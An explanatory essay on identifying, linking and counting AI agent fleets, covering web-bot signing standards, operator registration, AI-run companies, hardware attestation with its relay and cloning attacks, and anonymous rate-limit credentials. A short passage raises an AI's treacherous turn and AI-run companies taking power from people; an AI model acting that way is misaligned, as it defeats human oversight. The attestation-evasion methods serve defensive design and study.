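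Records of which instance created which could help reconstruct a fleet. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and an instance that responds by creating many others, each aimed at one person. If it creates 500, and their IDs all point back to it, an investigator who finds one can find all 501. But the user could write a short script that starts 500 instances separately. These would have no common ancestor, so only an attribute that identified the user would connect them. Chan and colleagues suggest that such an attribute may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, as when a company's AI system works with critical infrastructure.

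They also recommend only limited experiments with IDs, and would let instances without an ID keep using services. A payment service might limit the rate of requests from these instances rather than refuse them. To stop operators from evading the limits with duplicate accounts, it could put all unidentified agents under one shared limit, but then a single large fleet could use up most of it and leave little for the others.

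### The state of the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. According to IETF's *WG Action*, the group's first specifications were due in April 2026. The minutes of its November meeting in Montreal (IETF, 2025) record several participants asking what problem the protocol was supposed to solve. Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone could publish someone else's public key at their own address.

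Copying a public key can make it seem to belong to the wrong domain, though the copier can't use it to sign anything. The current draft recommends, but doesn't require, that a directory carry a signature from each key it lists, which the copier couldn't produce. The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, and it could still change.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file that describes an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The signing party writes the file itself. A site can verify where the file came from, but that check would not catch a false company name in it.

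People who work on log-in standards discussed a more basic confusion at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that existing client identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from a running copy of it. When an agent creates a sub-agent, it isn't obvious which of the two a service should identify, or whether it needs to identify either. The service may only need to check that the sub-agent has permission for what it is trying to do.

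Another session, called AUDIT, dealt with tracing what happens when people delegate tasks to agents and agents pass them on. Kühlewind (2026) records in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that the IETF had declined a request for such a session in July. The IETF's November agenda set aside half an hour to debate the scope and charter of a possible working group, and ruled out presentations of solutions. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) had already drafted a design in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, but as individuals, not for an IETF group. There is not yet a common standard for the mandatory logs that Srinivasan wants at every handoff.

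### Who vouches for the operator?

If a credential names an operator, someone has to check the name. The check could rely on vendors, company registers, or an issuer that gives each person exactly one credential. The table shows how well each option works against three common ways operators hide their identity.

| Who checks | Shell companies | Borrowed identities | Open-weight models run privately |
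|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Each looks like a separate customer unless the vendor investigates its owners | A stolen key or lent account carries someone else's name | There is no vendor |
| Company register | Each has a genuine registration, so linking depends on accurate records of owners | A paid front person can appear as owner | Works only where others demand proof of registration |
| One credential per person | Forming more companies doesn't give the owner more credentials | The operator can pay other people to use theirs | Works only where others demand the credential |

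Vendors often know less about their customers than one might expect. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone for 18 days because it couldn't verify nationality in real time. Anthropic and OpenAI do verify identities in special programmes for models with advanced hacking abilities. But each vendor sets its own criteria, so two vendors could both check an operator carefully without knowing that they had the same customer.

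Company registration gives a business a legal name, but it doesn't show that the person or agent using the name is entitled to use it. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that, at a November 2026 webinar, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated public digital systems strong at authenticating a person who approves an action, partial at showing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company.

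Better company credentials would not fix the problem of shell companies. The Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations, now has a digitally signed version that software can check, but a person with 50 companies could get 50 valid codes. Linking the companies requires a record of who ultimately owns each one, and governments differ on whether to collect this information. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to a federal ownership database.

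A credential limited to one per person would come closest to supporting uniqueness. Tools for Humanity, a company best known for using iris scans to check that nobody enrols twice, is working with Cloudflare on Trusted Agent Delegation. The proposal, published in November 2026, combines several levels of user identification with reputation and accountability systems. But people can rent out their credentials, at a price that might deter many spammers but not a large company. The method also suits individuals better than organisations, because a firm with 5,000 employees is one operator but could borrow a credential from each of them.

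An agent can borrow someone's identity without fraud, since many people give agents their passwords. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) explains that the log-in then looks like an ordinary human one, and the site records it under the customer's name. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a webinar by an identity company of that name, describes a hypothetical case in which Sarah lets a household assistant log in to her frequent-flyer account, and one night it redeems 120,000 miles. The airline can't tell whether her husband asked about a flight or an intruder took over the account.

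Meta and the software company Sierra published a draft protocol in October 2026 that would let agents sign in to websites under their own identities. A site would verify the agent and give it a session tied to the agent's key. Help Net Security reports that Descope, which sells log-in software, has built a product that supports the protocol and records the customer and the agent separately. Those records would show that a customer's agent redeemed miles, for example, but not who told it to.

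Privately run open-weight models are the hardest case. Their operators can sign requests like anyone else, and a company register or personal credential could confirm who they are. But no supplier of the model can make them identify themselves, so the websites, banks and other services that the agent uses have to require it.

### One number for many trading accounts

Financial regulation already has an identifier that links many accounts to one operator. A trading firm may use dozens of accounts at different brokers, and no single broker can see all of its trades. Under Rule 13h-1, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, a firm or person must register as a large trader if the trading it controls in exchange-listed US shares and options reaches 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month.

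1. The trader files a form with the SEC that lists its affiliates and the brokers it uses.
2. The SEC gives it a large-trader identification number.
3. The trader gives the number to all of its brokers and tells each one which accounts it applies to.
4. The brokers record the trades in those accounts under the number and report them to the SEC on request.

Suppose a firm buys 250,000 shares in a day through each of ten brokers. No broker sees a very large order, but the firm has bought 2.5 million shares and must register. After it registers, the SEC can ask all ten brokers for the trades under the firm's single ID number and combine them.

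The rule adds up the trading of every entity that a trader controls, so if one person directs the trades of fifty shell companies, they count as one large trader. It also forbids traders to split up their accounts to avoid registering. This test of control is close to the definition of an operator as whoever controls the agents' goals, tools and accounts.

Brokers must also watch for customers who should have registered but haven't. This works best when a customer does most of their trading through one broker. If the firm in the example didn't register, each of its ten brokers would see only an eighth of the daily threshold, and the SEC would have to find the connection some other way. The registration number makes it easy to link the accounts of traders who comply, and failing to register is a clear offence that the SEC can punish when it catches someone.

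A similar rule for agents might require any operator with more than 1,000 instances running at once to register and give its registration number to every vendor and cloud host it uses. If two vendors then reported agents under the same number, a regulator would know that both groups had the same operator. The regulator would also need instance IDs to avoid counting an agent twice if it used both vendors.

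The threshold and the limited disclosure also matter for privacy. Flanagan worries that if services can link a person's agents, they could piece together that the person is managing a medical condition, looking for a new job and wondering whether they can afford to retire. Under the SEC's rule, small investors don't need a number, and traders don't see the numbers of the people they trade with. An operator number could work the same way, visible to vendors and a regulator but not to ordinary websites. The websites would then be no better at linking agents than they are now, unless the regulator helped them.

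The comparison with stock trading is weakest when an operator uses no intermediary. Ordinary investors reach the stock market through licensed brokers, whom the SEC can inspect and fine, but an operator with an open-weight model and its own hardware doesn't need a vendor or a cloud host. Shares and dollars are also much easier to define than agent instances, so a rule for agents would have to specify what it counts before setting a threshold.

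### Companies run by AI and owned by people

Arbel and colleagues propose a different kind of registration. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. Like other companies, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

A company's human owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions to other agents. For instance, the manager might let one agent order office supplies worth up to $500 and another negotiate a lease but not sign it. A contract, loan application or transfer of property would count as the company's act only if it carried the certificate. If the company cheated a supplier, the supplier could trace the certificate to the company and its owners, who would be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The scheme is meant to provide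 thin identity, the link from an agent's action to a person.

Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives to establish thick identity, the sorting of AI systems into separate agents. Agents need resources to achieve their goals, and an A-corp would hold those resources. The agents controlling an A-corp would want to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since others might spend the resources on something else. A-corps full of conflicting agents should also do worse and tend to disappear. The law could then treat each surviving A-corp as one agent, without counting the copies inside it. This is a prediction about how agents would behave under a system that doesn't exist, and agents that misjudge one another's goals could still end up sharing an A-corp.

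Arbel and colleagues answer two objections besides the one that they treat software as human. The first is that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. The second is that AI-run companies could gradually take power from people. Human ownership is a weak protection against either danger if the owners can't follow what their companies are doing, and a fine won't deter a system that can put its assets beyond a court's reach.

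A registry of A-corps would make linking easier than Web Bot Auth does, because an investigator who found one company could search for every other company with the same owner. The search would fail if the owner registered companies in a front person's name, as happens with ordinary shell companies. An agent can also send spam, stuff a ballot or break into a network without the law recognising its actions, so it doesn't need a certificate to do these things. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and consider legal mandates. In their story of the householder and the defence contractor, even a mandate would have helped only if the contractor's network had refused connections from agents without a certificate.

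### Registration duties and signed traffic in late 2026

The registration duties closest to these proposals apply to AI products. The EU's AI Act requires companies to register high-risk AI systems in a database before selling them, and public authorities to register their use of such systems there. One entry can cover any number of running copies of a product. The act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but as Chan and colleagues point out, they may still not know which one.

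Rules for identifying agents themselves are at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST received about 650 responses to a concept paper it published in February 2026. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST is still looking for baseline requirements, including how to identify agents and distinguish them from people. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a group on identity for people and agents, and the group is collecting examples from governments. On 15 December, the UN General Assembly plans to discuss who should set the rules.

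Signing is mostly voluntary for now, and it is hard to say how many agents do it. Rijo puts machines at 57.4% of web requests, but that figure includes search crawlers and simple scripts as well as AI agents. Meunier and Major write that most requests carry no signature, and warn sites not to conclude anything from a missing one, since the sender could be a person or a bot. Google signs only some of its agents' requests. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google tells sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and other older checks.

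Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update. The count doesn't measure how much traffic these services produce or how many operators use them. A single entry for a popular agent may cover millions of people, and an operator who wants to stay hidden has no reason to apply.

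## What would trusted attestation add?

A signed identifier shows that a visitor holds a key, but not what software is using the key or how many copies of that software are running. Attestation can help with both. It is a statement about what software is running on a machine, signed with a key that hardware protects. If that software counts agents correctly, outsiders can verify that an operator runs at least a certain number. To verify that the operator doesn't run more, they also need to know about all its machines, or the services its agents use have to turn away agents without attestation.

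### How a machine proves what it is running

Remote attestation lets someone check a machine's software from a distance. For example, a website could use it to check whether an agent's server is running an approved program.

1. In the factory, the chip maker puts a secret in the chip. The chip derives a private key from the secret and uses it to sign reports. The maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
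2. When the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before running it. Measuring a program means calculating a hash of its code, so changing a single character gives a different result.
3. The checker sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce. Many designs also include a field that the program can fill in, for example with a hash of its own public key.
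5. The checker verifies the signature using the maker's certificate, looks for the right nonce, and compares the measurements with those of the approved software.

The nonce prevents the server from sending an old report, but it shows only that the chip signed the report recently. The measurements may date from when the machine started, so a program hijacked since then can still produce a good report.

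The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (IETF RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The server is the attester, the website is the relying party, and whoever checks the report is the verifier. The chip maker, which vouches for the chip, is an endorser. A reference value provider, such as the software's developer, supplies the measurements that the approved version should have.

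An agent that visits thousands of websites would probably use what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model. The agent sends its report to one verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to every website, so the websites don't need to interpret each chip maker's reports. In the background-check model, the agent gives its report to the website, which forwards it to a verifier. This takes an extra exchange, but the website gets a fresher result.

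Several kinds of hardware can sign such reports. One is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that works alongside the main processor. To record a measurement *m*, it replaces the value *R* in one of its registers with a hash of *R* and *m*. The final value depends on every program the machine loaded and on their order, so a later program can't erase the record of an earlier one without a restart. The TPM relies on other software to supply the measurements, so the checker has to trust the first program that supplies them.

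A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside the processor. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect an entire virtual machine. Even someone who controls the server's operating system can't normally read the protected memory. The attestation report covers only the software inside the protected area.

AI chips need their own protection because the cloud host could otherwise read the model in their memory. Bodea, Misono and colleagues built Omega, which connects AMD's protected virtual machines to Nvidia's H100 chips (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). The virtual machine and the chip check each other's attestation and communicate over a secure channel.

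### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report is good evidence that approved software started on a genuine device of a particular type. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the protected environment, an up-to-date list of approved measurements, and trust in the maker's attestation system. The report still shows more than a credential can, because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

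An attestation report doesn't show who owns the device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. Attestation can confirm that a laptop is healthy and comes from a certain manufacturer, but the same is true of millions of laptops that belong to other people.

Intel is developing a way to add the owner's name to attestation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a machine with a particular ID belongs to a named owner. The verifier matches that ID with the one in the machine's report. Intel's tool makes these statements valid for five years by default, so one could still be valid after the machine is sold unless the issuer picks a shorter period or tells verifiers about the sale.

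Even if an endorsement correctly identifies a machine's owner, the owner may not be the operator. If the furniture shop from the first section rents a server for its price-monitoring agents, the endorsement would identify the cloud host. The host would have to say separately which customer was renting the machine.

A report also doesn't show how many agents a device serves. One protected virtual machine may contain one agent or hundreds, and an AMD server can run about 500 of these machines. If the agents call a vendor's model, the operator's report covers their harness but not the model. Each report covers only one device, so it doesn't show whether the operator has others.

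### When a genuine machine answers for another

Suppose an inspector sends a challenge to ten of an operator's servers. All ten secretly forward it to an eleventh, which runs the approved software, and pass its answers back. The inspector receives ten valid reports, but they all describe the eleventh server. Researchers call this a relay or cuckoo attack. *simTPM* (2019) explains that the verifier can tell it is talking to a genuine TPM, but not whether that TPM is the intended one.

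If attestation reports include a unique chip ID, an inspector can tell when ten of them come from one machine. Some systems hide the ID for privacy. In Direct Anonymous Attestation, for example, a device proves only that it is one of a large group of genuine devices. The inspector then can't tell whether ten reports came from one machine or several, unless the scheme also reveals repeats.

Chip IDs don't help if the operator borrows ten clean machines. The inspector needs evidence that each answer comes from the machine being inspected. *PRA-TLS* (2026) provides this evidence using two protected programs that can derive the same key only if they run on the same machine. One program encrypts a nonce with its key, and the other tries to decrypt it. If the request has gone to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

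The inspector could also time the answers. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) discusses a proposal to use round-trip times to detect whether the trusted device is nearby. The test must be very quick, because forwarding a message to the next rack takes well under a millisecond. A TPM can take several hundred milliseconds to sign a report, so small variations in signing time would hide the delay added by a relay.

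Relays are a practical problem for attested internet connections too. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection during setup and proved that all seven could let a client accept evidence from a different machine. They recommend attesting after the connection is in place, and some developers have already switched.

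How much this matters depends partly on how a machine's private keys might leak. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that a relay attack on a well-designed connection requires a leaked key, and that getting one would take physical access. But this argument leaves out leaks caused by faulty software. Sardar and colleagues include them, along with keys that are predictable because the machine's random numbers were poor. A regulator who has to accept software that operators chose should probably assume that both can happen.

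### A launcher that counts agents

Software has to count the agents because the chip doesn't, and attestation can show that the software is the approved version. In one scheme built from existing parts, a registrar, perhaps a regulator or its contractor, approves a launcher, a program that starts agents and keeps track of them.

1. The operator installs the launcher in a protected environment on each machine. Only the launcher can start agents there.
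2. The launcher creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. The machine's report includes a hash of the public key. The registrar checks the report and the chip ID, then certifies the key under the operator's identifier.
3. Each time the launcher starts an instance, it raises a protected counter by one. It gives the instance a certificate containing the counter value, the operator's identifier and an expiry time ten minutes away.
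4. As long as the instance runs, the launcher renews its certificate under the same counter value. Once the instance stops, its certificate expires.
5. When the registrar sends a nonce, the launcher signs it together with the counter value and the number of instances now running.

The counter records how many instances have ever started, so it also provides a check on the number running. If it rises from 12,000 to 19,200 in a day, the machine has started 7,200 instances, or 300 an hour. If each lasts ten minutes on average, about 50 should be running at a time. A launcher that always reports five running instances would need investigating.

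As with signed identifiers, an operator can still use a shell company to make one fleet look like two.

The launcher's instance counter needs protection because the operator controls the disk and could restore yesterday's saved data, which would erase its record of every instance started since. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the standard solution. The hardware keeps a separate counter that can only go up, and the program stores that counter's current value whenever it saves its data. After a restart, the program compares the saved value with the hardware counter. If the saved value is lower, the data is an old copy.

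The counter has drawbacks. If the machine crashes after raising the counter but before saving the new value, an honest operator appears to have cheated. The counter is also tied to one server, so the launcher can't take it to another. Each increase takes several milliseconds, but at five milliseconds each, a launcher could still start 200 instances a second.

A more serious problem is that the operator can run two copies of the launcher on one machine, show one to the registrar and hide the other. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX doesn't limit the number of copies or provide a way to tell them apart. The researchers examined 72 proposed applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Three of those used protected counters, which stop a program from reverting to old data but don't stop a second copy from running.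 The counters also aren't available for SGX in the cloud.

The registrar can deal with most of this by accepting only one launcher key per chip. SGX copies can all read secrets that one of them saves to disk, but they can't copy each other's running memory. If the launcher never saves its private key, a second copy must create its own, and the registrar will see two keys from the same chip. It should then stop certifying the first key, since the machine may have restarted. An operator who falsely claims a restart could keep both copies working for at most ten minutes, until the first copy's certificates expire.

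Copies can also check for each other. Briongos and colleagues previously built CloneBuster, which detects another copy by its effect on the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. It reached an F1 score of up to 0.99, even when other software was using the cache heavily. It can't detect copies on other machines, so the registrar would still be necessary.

### Twenty machines with 50 instances each

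Suppose an operator reports 20 machines. The registrar challenges them all at once, and each launcher answers that it has 50 instances running. If the reports are valid and contain 20 different chip IDs, the operator has at least

20 × 50 = 1,000

instances. The operator can't inflate the number by making up a machine, because it couldn't sign a valid report for it.

The registrar has to question all 20 machines at the same time. If it took an hour to question them one by one, the operator could start 50 instances on each machine just before its turn and stop them afterwards. The 20 truthful reports would add up to 1,000 instances, although only 50 had been running at any moment. A deadline of a few seconds for all the machines prevents this.

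The count also depends on what the launcher treats as an instance. If each of the 50 has four sub-agents that the launcher can't see, the real number is 5,000. The minimum of 1,000 is still correct, but not very informative. An operator who wants to impress investors could also inflate the count by starting 1,000 agents that sit idle. These would be genuine instances, so a regulator that wants to know how much the agents do should also ask about their model calls.

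### What it takes to establish a maximum

Now suppose the operator has another 30 machines that it doesn't report, each also running 50 instances, for a total of 2,500 instances. The reports from the first 20 machines are the same as before, so checking them more carefully wouldn't reveal the other 1,500.

A complete inventory of the operator's machines would solve part of the problem. Chip makers know their first buyers, cloud hosts know their customers, and inspectors can visit a building and count the servers. But chips get resold, an operator can rent from hosts abroad, and inspectors can't visit a building they don't know about. Missing even one machine can cause a large undercount. If 20 machines run 50 instances each and a 21st runs 500, missing the 21st leaves out a third of the instances.

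The inventory can't be limited to AI chips either. When an agent uses a hosted model, the model runs on the vendor's AI chips, and the operator needs only an ordinary computer for the harness. Thousands of agents could run on office computers that nobody would think to list.

Agents can also go uncounted on known machines. A protected environment's report doesn't cover the rest of the machine, so an operator could run 50 attested instances inside the environment and 200 ordinary ones outside it. Across 20 machines, that would leave 4,000 agents uncounted. To rule this out, the attestation must cover everything the machine runs, or inspectors must establish that the machine has no capacity left. A capacity estimate usually gives only a loose maximum for the number of agents a machine could run.

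Services could instead refuse agents without attestation. Intel describes how an employer can do this on a small scale by recording the hardware IDs of the devices it owns and letting staff use its services only from those. The employer doesn't need to know about any other devices, because they can't get in.

Suppose all vendors and websites refuse unattested agents. The registrar has certified 20 launchers for the operator, and each runs at most 50 instances at once. At most 1,000 of the operator's agents can then use those services at the same time. If the reports also establish a minimum of 1,000, the regulator has an exact number. Other agents may be running, but they can't call a vendor's model or buy anything from a shop.

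Websites would struggle to enforce the rule, because they can't refuse an agent that they mistake for a person. A vendor can enforce it more easily by demanding a certificate with every API request, whether a person or an agent sent it. That would limit the agents that use hosted models, but not those that run open-weight models on undeclared machines.

An attested agent could also pass on requests from agents running elsewhere under its own certificate. If it does this for 100 agents, services will count one agent instead of 101. The launcher would have to block such incoming requests, which is difficult when legitimate agents routinely take instructions from other agents. Otherwise the rule limits the number of certificates in use, not the number of agents, much as a vendor's limits apply to accounts.

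### Attestation by the operator, the host or the vendor

The scheme so far relies on the operator's own machines. Cloud hosts and vendors can also attest to what they run, each for a different part of the fleet.

| Who attests | What the attestation can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The number of instances on the machines it declares | Undeclared machines |
| Cloud host | Which machines are in its data centres and, if it adds this, who rents them | Machines elsewhere, and customers who rent for someone else |
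| Vendor | Which model answered and how many sessions each account had | Other vendors, self-hosted models and the operators behind a reseller |

The cloud host has an advantage when the registrar doesn't trust the operator with the hardware. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the ID of every chip it manages. A verifier checks the machine's ordinary report and then looks for a certificate with the same chip ID. The organisation can cancel the certificate when it sells the machine. Sakurai tested the method with Intel and AMD formats and with an emulated version of Arm's, since no Arm hardware of this type was in production.

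Sakurai argues that other ways of tying a machine to its host are narrower or more expensive. AMD can issue special signing keys to cloud providers, and Intel's ownership endorsements work only with Intel's processors. Data Center Execution Assurance, described in *Mind the Gap*, combines the chip maker's certificate with one from the data centre operator, but requires a TPM. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Adding a machine can require members to witness it in person, followed by a majority vote.

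All of these can help show where a machine is, but a register of machines doesn't automatically show which customer controls each one. To build an inventory, hosts would have to add the customer's operator identifier and send the records to the same registrar. If three hosts report 12, five and three machines for an operator, the registrar gets the 20 in the example, but it can't tell whether a fourth host has more of the operator's machines.

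Vendor attestation would be most useful when the vendor is also the operator. For example, an attested launcher could have helped show that OpenAI ran at least the 10,000 or so Navier–Stokes agents it reported. After the RubyGems attack, attested logs could have helped an auditor check what OpenAI's agents had done, if the agents involved had run under the launcher.

### Current proposals and their cost

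Most proposals for attested agents are designed to establish what software an agent runs or how it behaves. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes CrossGuard, which ties each agent's identity to its protected environment and lets Intel and AMD environments verify one another. It also covers SVIP, a method for checking that a particular model produced a particular output. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents protected hardware as an alternative that needs less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical proofs that reveal only that a claim is true.

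Some proposals cover what happens after the program starts. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for computing clusters that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit its permitted job and looks for patterns across agents that share the cluster. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines the RFC 9334 roles with records of agents' actions. These additions could help an investigator find out which attested agent took a given action.

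*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) places identity, trust and attestation checks before the agent's model runs, and another check before each tool call. In its simulation, the model refused an outside attacker without credentials only 20% of the time, while requiring a signed identity stopped the attacker every time. That improvement came from signatures, so it doesn't show how much the hardware adds.

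Standards for such systems are mostly unfinished. Some proposals for the Ethereum blockchain use protected hardware, but *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards dealing directly with AI agents were final.

Checking a report takes little time. Sakurai's chip certificates added 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, or 36% of the ordinary check's time. On SGX they added 5.5 milliseconds, but this was only 4.5% because the ordinary check there included a call to a remote service. Designs that use a TPM are slower. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one. But a registrar that counts a fleet once a minute could wait half a second.

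Giving every agent its own protected virtual machine causes much longer delays. Bodea and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds, which would add 3% to a ten-minute run but make a ten-second job take nearly three times as long. In their simulation of 10,000 agents handling a million prompts over 12 hours, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with ordinary containers (lightweight packages that share an operating system). One in a hundred delays was over 38 seconds, 22.5 times the equivalent figure for containers.

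Omega avoids most of this overhead by running many agents in one protected virtual machine and keeping them separate inside it. It also reuses earlier measurements of the parts that don't change. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega matches the performance of systems without protected hardware. But the chip's report covers the whole virtual machine, so anyone who wants a count of the agents inside has to trust Omega's software for it, as with the launcher.

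### Phones already attest against bots

Device attestation is already common on phones. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity let an app's server check that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app on a genuine device. A bot that imitates the app from a rented server normally fails this check. Birkholz and colleagues also give the example of FIDO, a login system in which the user's device checks a fingerprint or PIN and the website needs assurance that the device can be trusted.

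Apple and Google also offer limited help with counting. Apple's DeviceCheck lets a developer store two bits of data for each device, which is enough to record that a phone has already claimed a free trial. Google can report roughly how many integrity checks an app has recently requested on the same device. Neither company gives apps a permanent serial number for the device, because apps could use it to track people.

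These checks don't work well against phone farms, which are collections of real phones that software controls. The phones and apps are genuine, so they pass. An AI agent that reads the screen and taps buttons can operate them as a person would, and attestation doesn't show whether anyone is holding the phone.

Attestation makes each identity more expensive. If a second-hand phone costs $50 and a service allows five accounts per device, 1,000 accounts require 200 phones, or $10,000. That would put off many spammers. But the operator can reuse the same phones on every other service, so the cost per account falls with each one. Phone farms can also rent out their devices, so two accounts on one device may have different operators.

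### Trusting the hardware and its makers

The registrar's minimum of 1,000 holds only if the operator can't forge reports. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that it planned no fix. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considered such attacks out of scope.

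Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that these environments are supposed to protect against physical access. The makers' position is more reasonable for a cloud customer, whose host keeps strangers out of the building. It works badly for counting agents that an operator runs on its own premises, because the operator has physical access and may have a reason to cheat.

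Moving the machines to an independent cloud host removes the operator's physical access, but the registrar then has to trust the host. Tom's Hardware reported a flaw in AMD's server platform that let a malicious host forge attestation reports without physical access.

Stealing the key from one chip doesn't let the operator invent others, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that chip's ID. If the registrar believes the operator may have broken into at most three of the 20 machines, it can rely on the other 17, which gives a minimum of 17 × 50 = 850. If the counts differ between machines, it should leave out the three largest. But if all 20 machines are in the operator's own locked building, the registrar may have no good reason to assume that the operator broke into at most three.

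A failure at the chip maker would be worse. Birkholz and colleagues warn that if someone compromises the process that puts keys into devices, attackers can forge evidence. An operator with access to such keys could report machines that don't exist, and even the minimum would be unreliable. Makers can also end support for their products, as Intel did when it dropped SGX from its newer desktop processors.

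Requiring attestation would give a few chip makers a say in whose agents can use the internet. A new manufacturer would have to persuade registrars to trust its certificates, and a registrar in one country might refuse chips from another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) leaves protected hardware out of its proposal for agent identities so that the proposal would work as widely as possible.

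Open hardware could support attestation if its maker put protected keys in the chips, since publishing a design doesn't reveal those keys. But attestation is incompatible with machines that their owners fully control, because it convinces outsiders only if the owner can't extract the signing key or change what the chip reports. Even an honest person who builds a computer to avoid such restrictions can't prove to a stranger what it is running.

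A compromise would be to require attestation only for large fleets, whose operators can more easily afford suitable servers. This seems fairer to hobbyists, but it makes the maximum easier to evade. An operator with 1,000 attested agents could run another 5,000 by posing as 500 hobbyists with ten each, and attestation alone would not reveal that those hobbyists were fake.

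## Can a per-operator limit be enforced without naming the operator?

A site can use anonymous credentials to cap an operator's activity without learning who the operator is, however many agents share the allowance. A limit on each operator would stop a large fleet from passing as hundreds of small ones. Putting the operator's name or number on every agent could also enforce the limit, but websites could then track what a private person's agents do. With anonymous credentials, the site can't count the operator's agents or find out who was behind a harmful one, and the cap fails if the operator can borrow other people's credentials.

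### A number that links a fleet also links a person's errands

As Flanagan warns, services could combine what they know about a person whose agents all carry the same identifier. For example, an airline that knew about the person's medical condition could learn from a recruitment site that they were looking for a new job.

Sites could also use identifiers to block agents they dislike. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives three examples: shops blocking price-comparison bots, housing sites blocking bots that check for discrimination, and government sites blocking bots that track law enforcement. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) defends automated access to public information more generally, because people use it to find, preserve and analyse what is online.

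However, Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) describes how people who browse through a VPN or block fingerprinting already get more CAPTCHAs, registration walls and refusals, because sites can no longer tell them from bots. Sites that can't distinguish a personal agent from an abusive one often block both.

Much of the argument for traceability comes from publishers. Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace* reports that one account tried to open about a million Financial Times articles in eight hours, from roughly 700,000 IP addresses. That is about 35 articles a second but fewer than two per address, so a limit on each address would not have stopped it. US publishers are lobbying for a Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require such crawlers to identify themselves and their purpose, and British and American publishers want a similar law in the UK.

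The newspaper could have limited the downloading without a name, however. A cap of 100 articles an hour would have held that account to 800, whoever owned it. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do harm because they operate at scale, so a site only needs to know whether a visitor is staying within a reasonable limit. This argument is convincing for scraping and spam, but much less so for fraud or a break-in, where a single request can do the damage and the victim needs to know who is responsible.

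### A hundred one-time tags an hour

To enforce a limit anonymously, an issuer checks each operator once and makes sure that it has no other credential. The operator then chooses a secret number *k*, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. For each use of a site, the operator's software calculates a tag:

*t* = *F*ₖ(site, period, *i*), where *i* is a whole number from 1 to *n*.

*F* is a keyed function, like a hash with a secret *k* mixed in. The same inputs always give the same tag, but the tags look random to anyone who doesn't have *k*. The counter *i* numbers the operator's uses, and *n* is the limit.

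1. An agent sends the site a tag and a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the issuer signed *k*, that the tag comes from *k*, and that *i* is between 1 and *n*.
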